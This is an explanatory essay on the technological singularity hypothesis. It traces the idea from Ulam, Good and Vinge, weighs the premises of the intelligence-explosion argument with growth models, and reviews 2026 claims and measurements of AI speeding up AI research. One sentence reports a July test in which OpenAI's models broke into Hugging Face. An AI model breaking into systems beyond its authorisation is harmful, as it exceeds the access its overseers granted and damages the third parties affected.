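# The technological singularity hypothesis and the hopes and fears attached to it

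## What the singularity hypothesis says

The technological singularity hypothesis is the claim that once technology produces minds better than human minds at improving minds, each improvement will help bring about the next, progress will speed up, and human ability will fall far behind. The new minds could be computer programs or people whose brains technology has enhanced. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Outside the specialist literature, people usually attach other predictions to the word, such as that a singularity will end death, make money pointless, or put robots in charge.

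In 2026 several people who build or finance artificial intelligence began to say that the singularity had arrived. In late July Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, wrote "The singularity is here" in the text of his 17 October lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, which he published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later Elon Musk posted on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the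 Singularity", as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk within hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes his full reply. LeCun wrote that we have superintelligence but still no level-5 autonomous driving (a car that needs no human in any conditions), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

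It is hard to tell who is right because it is unclear what they disagree about. Altman does not define the singularity in his quoted remarks. Clark's definition concerns the speed of science. Musk treats the arrival of superintelligence as the sign of the singularity, while LeCun disputes the claim about superintelligence and does not address the singularity. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, had already complained after Altman's podcast, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that none of the executives had ever defined the word. The complaint is fair, but the literature offers several definitions that conflict with one another.

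### Where the word comes from

This use of "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which gave the appearance "of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam was summarizing the conversation and put no quotation marks around this sentence, though he did put them around von Neumann's remark just before it. Later writers often treat the sentence as von Neumann's own forecast. The "singularity" in it is a break in human affairs caused by fast technological change, and the sentence doesn't mention machine minds.

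The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Whether the explosion would happen, and how fast it would be, depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further improvement speeds up as researchers, human or machine, become more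 capable.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) combined Ulam's idea of a break in human history with Good's idea of ultraintelligent machines. He expected technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he described four ways this could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users could "wake up" together, people and computers could become so closely linked that each pair counts as one superhuman mind, or biologists could improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress driven by such minds will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

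Vinge saw that von Neumann, as far as Ulam's sentence shows, had been thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. Elsewhere in the same paper, he describes a future in which engineers never manage to automate the complexity of designing new hardware. Performance curves would level off in the early 2000s, and the machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever wake up. People would probably call it a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. That future would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge therefore calls two things the essence of the Singularity, superhuman minds and the runaway. He presumably thought they would occur together, but one can occur without the other, and the definition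 has to account for such cases.

He also made the event horizon claim, that people cannot foresee what will follow the arrival of greater-than-human minds. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future.

Kurzweil emphasized the acceleration leading up to the singularity. According to Eden's account of his 2005 book in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys grows at an accelerating rate, and this process ends in a merger of human biology with technology. Kurzweil returned to the subject in 2024 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Marcus quotes a definition from a TIME interview with Kurzweil, in which the singularity is the moment when people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and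 become "much smarter". Good, by contrast, described a machine with no human component.

### Three schools that get mixed together

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for enough different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted its users into schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he lists |
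|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything that people have known | To know what a superhuman mind would do you must be as smart as it is, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
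| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and minds surge to superintelligence before they reach physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims are compatible. Each technological advance could help produce the next at a human pace for centuries, until technology can improve minds, and the improved minds could then make further improvements and produce a strange world. The strong claims, however, cannot all be true. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the long-running trend of computer chips doubling in density every couple of years, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the technology of 2099. On the strong event horizon view, nobody can do this, because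 it would require outguessing a mind far better than their own. On the strong intelligence explosion view, the prediction is wrong because researchers would by then think at the speed of transistors, and progress would outpace the old trend.

Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, between the event horizon and the explosion. Predicting that minds will surge upward until they hit physical limits contradicts the claim that this period cannot be predicted. The event horizon claim looks weaker. It rests on an analogy with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue. That is true, but a spectator who has no idea of the next move can still say with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, we can know a good deal about how capable a better mind will be without knowing what it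 will do. The core form of the claim, that the future will be very strange, does not have this problem.

Yudkowsky calls a fourth meaning "apocalyptism" and finds it in people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article. It holds that some unspecified huge thing is going to happen and that the people who expect it are cranks. He also rejects an old definition of the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it slows down. He objects that this definition has no premises and no conclusion. Every process that speeds up and later slows down has such a moment, so identifying it doesn't explain what causes it or what follows. By this standard, a definition of the singularity hypothesis should include a claim that one thing will bring about another.

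### Eden's formula

Amnon Eden, who runs the Sapience Project, a London think tank, edited a volume of essays on the singularity, each with a rebuttal. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Almost every author means something different by acceleration. Good applies the term to intelligence, Kurzweil to computation per dollar, the economist Robin Hanson to economic output, and the physicist Eric Chaisson to the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given mass. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, which lasts a few hours in some accounts and decades in others. Eden traces the singularity metaphor to black holes, where an outsider cannot see past the event horizon and whoever crosses it cannot return. He describes superintelligence as a level of ability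 at which an IQ test no longer measures anything.

Eden then divides the accounts in two. In one scenario artificial minds overtake us, and the writers are mostly afraid. In the other, people enhance themselves, and the writers are mostly hopeful, since they imagine descendants free of disease and hunger. He blames much of the confusion on using the word "singularity" for both, because it can then mean either humanity's worst disaster or its greatest triumph, and journalists mix the two up. The division is useful, but fear and hope don't match the two scenarios as closely as he suggests. Vinge began by hoping that enhancement would be safer, but ended up warning that it might create a sinister elite whose brains still carry the habits of deadly competition.

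### The core hypothesis

The core hypothesis is that *minds improved by technology will speed up the improvement of minds until they far exceed the best human minds.* This fairly small claim is all these writers need in common to be arguing about the same thing. The minds at the end of the process are superintelligences, meaning artificial or enhanced human minds that far exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

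The parts of the core hypothesis come from the sources above. "Minds improved by technology" covers all four of Vinge's routes and both of Eden's scenarios. "Speed up the improvement of minds" refers to the loop Yudkowsky describes and to Vinge's runaway. "Until they far exceed the best human minds" refers to Vinge's superhumanity and Good's ultraintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones, is one mechanism that would make the core hypothesis true. Another would be enhanced people designing better enhancements.

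The core hypothesis is deliberately stated without a date or speed, so accepting it does not commit anyone to Vinge's 2030 or to an explosion within days. It also leaves out the claim that technology in general accelerates, so a person could accept it and still expect medicine and construction to progress slowly for a long time. The event horizon claim is left out too, because it concerns what we can foresee rather than what will happen.

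The biggest omission from this definition is Eden's discontinuity, a break in human affairs. People expect superintelligence to cause such a break, but whether it does depends on what the new minds do, who controls them, and how governments and markets respond. Chaisson, as Eden reports his position, accepts acceleration and even superintelligence as the next evolutionary leap, but denies that on a cosmic scale this step would matter more than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. If the definition included the break, Chaisson would count as rejecting the singularity, when he is disputing its importance. Worse, including the break would settle part of the question of what a singularity would do to human life before anyone had investigated it.

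The core hypothesis leaves out the break in human affairs because a definition that included the consequences could not be used to decide whether they follow. A purist could fairly object that this omits what the word "singularity" was chosen to convey, since Ulam's sentence was only about the break.

### Hard cases

The definition can be applied by treating improvement as a series of generations, each better than the last by a comparable amount. Let *T*ₙ be the time the *n*th generation takes. The core hypothesis is that, over a long run of generations, each takes less time than the one before (*T*ₙ₊₁ < *T*ₙ) because better minds are doing the work, and that the run takes those minds far beyond the best human ones.

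That picture depends on what counts as "a comparable amount" of progress. Marcus objects that intelligence has many dimensions, with much progress on some and little on others. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors at the University of Sydney, make a similar point in The Week's round-up *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, arguing that humans and machines are not advancing along a single scale. The definition of superintelligence is compatible with this, since it counts tasks and needs no single scale. The objection is a bigger problem for the intervals, because two observers who weigh the tasks differently may disagree about whether progress is speeding up, though in clear cases the weighting won't matter.

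In a hypothetical world with fast growth but no superintelligence, companies run millions of copies of a program about as good as a competent engineer. Science and industry advance rapidly as a result, but no program ever gets much better than that. Someone in the accelerating change school could call this a singularity. Vinge would not, since it is close to his glut of riches. The core hypothesis is false in this world, however rich the world becomes.

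It is less obvious whether the core hypothesis covers a superintelligence that takes a century to arrive. That depends on whether the intervals between generations shrink because each generation of minds does research faster than the last. If six generations take 30, 22, 16, 12, 9 and 6 years for that reason, 95 years in all, the core hypothesis is true, although nobody alive at the start would have noticed anything like an explosion. If instead ten generations take ten years each, because the problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better, the world still has superintelligence at the end of the century, but the core hypothesis is false. The verdicts differ because the hypothesis is a claim about how superintelligence comes about, and whether it will come at all is a separate question.

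A single jump followed by a plateau would have one of Vinge's two essences, superhumanity, without the other, a runaway. For example, ordinary researchers might build a brain-computer interface that lifts its users far above any genius, and those users might then look for a next step and never find one. The core hypothesis would be false in that case, because unimproved minds made the only improvement. It would be true if the plateau came after a long run of improvements at shrinking intervals. A ceiling is compatible with the hypothesis as long as it is high enough, and even Yudkowsky's strong claim has the surge stopping at physical limits.

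### What the claims of 2026 amount to

None of the three men has shown that the core hypothesis has come true, and two of them may not have meant to claim that it has. Showing this is difficult partly because the hypothesis describes a process with an end point, and such a process can begin and then stall. If improved minds are now helping to improve minds, this could be the early stage of a singularity or the years before a disappointing plateau.

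The meaning of Altman's claim depends on whose definition of the singularity one accepts. ABC News describes it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. This is the first step in the loop, and it has probably begun to some extent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the round-up in The Week, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, though he adds that current systems cannot go on learning. But this definition falls well short of the core hypothesis because it leaves out whether the loop gets faster and where it ends. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) instead describes AI-driven progress that outruns people's ability to predict or control it, which is much nearer to Vinge's event horizon claim. It connects the remark to Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that humanity had already passed the "event horizon" and that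 the change would be gradual. Marcus replies that people can still switch the systems off, and that a human started the July test in which OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face. Bostrom comments that someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon while everything still seems the same as before. If the analogy holds, the calm of daily life is not evidence against Altman, but Altman cannot know that he is right either.

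Clark is the only one of the three who defines his terms. He uses "the singularity" to mean that AI systems "drastically increase the pace of overall scientific and technical progress", so that humans find it hard to keep up. He then quotes Vinge on what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, but his own definition doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence. Fast growth without it would satisfy his definition, so Clark's claim belongs with accelerating change, with AI as the cause.

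His evidence doesn't quite show even that. He lists proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, drugs in trials, and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely. He says that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. These are impressive examples of what AI can contribute, but lines of code measure output rather than progress. His definition requires the pace of science as a whole to rise, which he expects in the coming years. He also points out that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has risen, so the trend he expects would be a reversal. That may well happen, but by his own definition the most he can say for 2026 is that the signs have appeared.

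Musk makes the boldest claim, and his evidence for it, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is the narrowest. The proof would be an extraordinary achievement if it stands, and Alpöge credits it to himself and Claude together. But superintelligence means far exceeding the best human minds in *nearly every* intellectual task, and even a hundred theorems cannot establish that. LeCun's examples are a reasonable way to question breadth, but NDTV quotes users who replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars better than human drivers already carry paying passengers. Driving also may not be an intellectual task in Good's sense.

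LeCun also chooses skills that children pick up quickly because of how he views intelligence. Earlier in the year, he had argued that intelligence shows in solving new problems without training, not in stored knowledge or skills (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026). By that standard, a system that needs billions of hours of driving data fails even if it ends up driving well. Musk and LeCun are therefore partly discussing different questions, since Musk is talking about what a system achieves and LeCun about how it learns.

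LeCun's reply does not refute the core hypothesis, however. A system that cannot drive a car might still be very good at designing the next system, in which case the intervals between systems would still shrink. Musk's claim would not confirm the hypothesis either, even if superintelligence had arrived on 22 November. He would still have had to show that improved minds had sped up its arrival, because otherwise he would be describing the single jump.

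Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity", which even Marcus allows is safer than other claims made this year. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the whole discussion as "made up", according to The Week. Marcus's list of tests is more useful than that dismissal, but it mixes two kinds of question. He asks whether current AI matches the best humans on ten tasks, which bears on the core hypothesis, and counts at most two that it can do. He also asks about consequences, namely whether employers have stopped rehiring and whether an age of abundance has begun.

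The public associates the singularity more with its consequences than with better minds, and three expectations are common. The first is immortality. People hope that better minds, or our own enhanced ones, will defeat disease and ageing so that people stop dying. The second is the end of money, because people expect machines to make goods so plentiful that prices and wages lose their purpose. The third is robot domination, the fear that machines will rule or destroy us. Most people picture this as an uprising, but Eden notes that nearly all serious accounts reject that picture.

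## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good got from his ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in one sentence. With the unstated steps written out, his argument has five premises:

1. People can build a machine that surpasses the best humans at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So that machine can design better machines than people can, and its successors can do the same.
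4. Each gain in ability brings further gains that are large enough to keep the process going.
5. No ceiling stops the process early.

If all five premises are true, machines will speed up the improvement of machines until they far surpass us, and the core hypothesis is true. Good stated the first three and wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that conclusion also depends on premises 4 and 5, which are the subject of most of the serious disagreement. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some input.

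Recursive self-improvement usually means AI helping to build better AI, but people disagree about what counts. A July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists the rival uses: any feedback from AI into AI development, feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and development that runs without people. Cunningham and his co-authors ask instead whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same.

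Premise 1 is stronger than it needs to be. A system that excelled at AI research but was very poor at contract law could still start the process. The argument also does not depend on a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for improvement in the next.

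### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in 2010. He wrote "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a war or a decision to stop. A worldwide ban on AI research would therefore prevent the explosion without refuting his argument.

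The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence always brings a matching rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can build a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent again, the gains never shrink. In support, he argued that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet that was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance.

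Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. First, the example comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

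Both points seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support. But the core hypothesis only needs the gains to hold up until machines are far more capable than the best humans.

### The growth equation

Economists often model research with an equation based on the work of Charles Jones, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the capability of AI, measured as efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the speed by only about 41%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that the same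 researchers can achieve.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, *L* grows in step with *A*, and we can write *A* in place of *L*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+λ−β)

The time *A* takes to double is proportional to *A*^(β−λ). Each doubling starts from twice the level of the last, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Doublings therefore get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if β is larger. The table shows three cases with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year.

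| λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | the same length | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, about 7.7 times the first, so in the model *A* becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the equation must stop being true before then because of something it leaves out, such as the supply of electricity. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model which implied that, if population growth continued as it had, there would be infinitely many people by 2026. The growth was real, but it slowed, and demographers now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

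This is also the only sense in which the technological singularity resembles a mathematical one. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth, the middle row, which never reaches infinity in finite time. By contrast, the model in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad describes it, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18 months.

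The previous section defined the core hypothesis by intervals between generations that are better "by a comparable amount", and the equation shows that the result depends on how that amount is measured. In the bottom row, where each doubling takes longer than the last, going from 1 to 2 takes a year, from 2 to 3 takes eight months, and from 3 to 4 takes six. Each equal step is faster than the one before, but the second doubling, from 2 to 4, takes fourteen months, two more than the first. Doublings are the better measure, since with equal steps even a process whose growth rate is falling would satisfy the hypothesis. Premise 4 then amounts to the claim that λ is larger than β, or at least stays larger for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues stress that these quantities can change over time, so a real acceleration could last for a few years and then fade.

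### Are clever machines good at building machines?

Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, accepts that machines will probably surpass us. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he rejects the core hypothesis, that a runaway will follow.

He thinks one of his strongest arguments is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. A system that learns to recognize speech does not learn to improve its own learning algorithm in the process. In his words, "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves." Humans also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. He also adapts an old point of Vinge's about speed, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

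The argument about learning succeeds against Chalmers's claim that once machine learning has produced a human-level AI, an improved learning algorithm will probably follow soon. It is weaker if the machine can do everything an AI researcher can do, because improving learning algorithms is part of that job. Walsh's remark about deep learning is also dated, since AI systems now write much of the code companies use to build their successors, though so far mostly as assistants to human researchers.

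AI does much worse without people directing it. The Decoder reported on a METR test that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that they spent about 16 hours on each further one percent improvement. Six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, started from a version that people had already heavily optimized and made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had made the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents of this kind to robots that help pick an orchard's low-hanging fruit.

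Skill at AI research might also fail to carry over to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy, and they think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common inference that general superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI research is automated. If automated AI research produced systems that were excellent at mathematics and programming but mediocre at most other things, the core hypothesis would be false, because superintelligence covers nearly every intellectual task. Defenders can reply that a good enough AI researcher would eventually learn to train the missing skills. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this too, since a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from far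 fewer examples.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known objection to premise 4 is that research runs into diminishing returns. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The fish that are easiest to catch go first, and those that remain are shrewder and live deeper. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen over that time, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research.

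Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI systems doing the research might avoid this difficulty. He grants that machines would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them. Even a small rate of decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

The equation already includes this decline, as β. Thorstad says his claim concerns what a *fixed* amount of research effort achieves, but in the loop the effort grows, because each improvement in AI adds to it. Under Moore's law, progress stayed steady while ideas got much harder to find, because research effort grew fast enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up even while each further improvement takes more work. The crux is therefore whether AI adds research effort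 faster than the problems get harder, not just whether they get harder.

Walsh describes a more drastic version, in which each generation improves by only half as much as the last. Such a system could go on improving forever without exceeding twice its starting ability. This assumption is much more pessimistic than λ falling short of β. In the table's bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the one before, yet *A* still grows a thousandfold in 20 years and has no upper limit.

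Walsh also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote in 2011 with Mark Greaves that progress in understanding cognition is slowed by a "complexity brake", because the deeper we go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge we need and the more complicated our theories become. The objection applies to Good's own route, since he thought that building an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Engineers have since made most of their progress by training larger networks on more data, without first working out how people think. This avoids Allen's brake in its original form, but the complexity of the AI systems themselves could slow engineers in a similar way.

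### Chips, data and ceilings

The slowest necessary part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the running time can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all. The whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could end a burst of progress in AI. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, but it cannot more than double until somebody improves the other procedure.

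Computing power is the bottleneck that people worry about most. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even a million AI researchers would make little progress without chips to run experiments on. Better algorithms may also need larger machines to be effective. In the extreme case that the economists describe, algorithmic improvements stop helping once they outpace the available chips, and capability doesn't increase until more chips arrive.

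Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguish three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help to make more chips. A shortage of chips would slow progress in software without closing the other two routes. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips. These loops are a reasonable answer to the claim that a shortage of computing power would stop the process for good, but a weaker answer to the claim that it would slow the process down, because factories and power stations take years to build and local opposition can stop them. In the United States, data centre projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years.

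Data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the optimists' answer that AI can make its own training data wherever checking a solution is easier than finding one. A model can produce thousands of mathematics problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. But this works best in mathematics and programming, so it favours narrow progress.

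Premise 5 is that no ceiling intervenes early. Everyone agrees that there are limits somewhere, so the question is how soon they would be reached. Thorstad notes that the best circuits already have transistors only about ten atoms across. Walsh sees no reason to think that our intelligence is close to the limit, and equally little reason to think that the limit is far above us. He also points out that some problems are so hard that even exponentially growing ability would not be enough to solve them. But a superintelligence would only have to do far better than people, who face the same hard problems, and Walsh thinks that electronic machines probably have much higher limits than brains do. Premise 5 therefore seems the least promising one to attack, though nobody has shown where the ceiling is.

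Thorstad's remaining objection is that while computing power has grown exponentially, performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting has improved only linearly. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds implausible. The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure performance, as Walsh warns in a different context. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. Algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues use, rose by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026 on one simple measure. But efficiency is not intelligence, and Thorstad can still fairly ask what it would mean for a machine to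 be a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Thorstad's first objection, in a 2024 paper, was that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that nobody had supplied any. Some evidence now exists, mostly from companies that build AI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for the previous year's models, and staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much AI contributes. The loop's strength also depends on how much that contribution speeds up the next model.

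Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this strength. In their model an acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than one:

- The return to research, which corresponds to λ/β in the growth equation. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI capability to greater efficiency. They put it at about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.
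- The response of research effort to greater capability, which is the number that nobody knows well.

For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would therefore have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. The economists took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs, even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

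They describe the calculation as rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. Staff productivity overstates the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one part of research. But they think the return per point has been rising, so an average over about eighteen months may understate the latest value. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way, but that they cannot rule one out in the near future.

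In the same month, the futurist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the economists' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. The gap shows how uncertain the inputs are. Naam also argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research and that each further speed-up would need exponentially more money and chips. His last argument, that there was no sign yet of faster progress, no longer holds.

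METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first detailed outside study of the question. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

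METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. People still direct the work, and the gain comes mainly from using AI as a research assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

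Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The tests favour tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Outsiders must therefore take a lot on trust, including METR's opinion, held with little confidence, that no major bottleneck would stop further progress in the next twelve months.

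Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the economists' calculation, a twelvefold gain spread over 16 points would almost exactly meet the threshold. But the newer models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points, and METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. If the company as a whole moves twice as fast while its staff feel twelve times as productive, most of the individual gain is not carrying over to the company.

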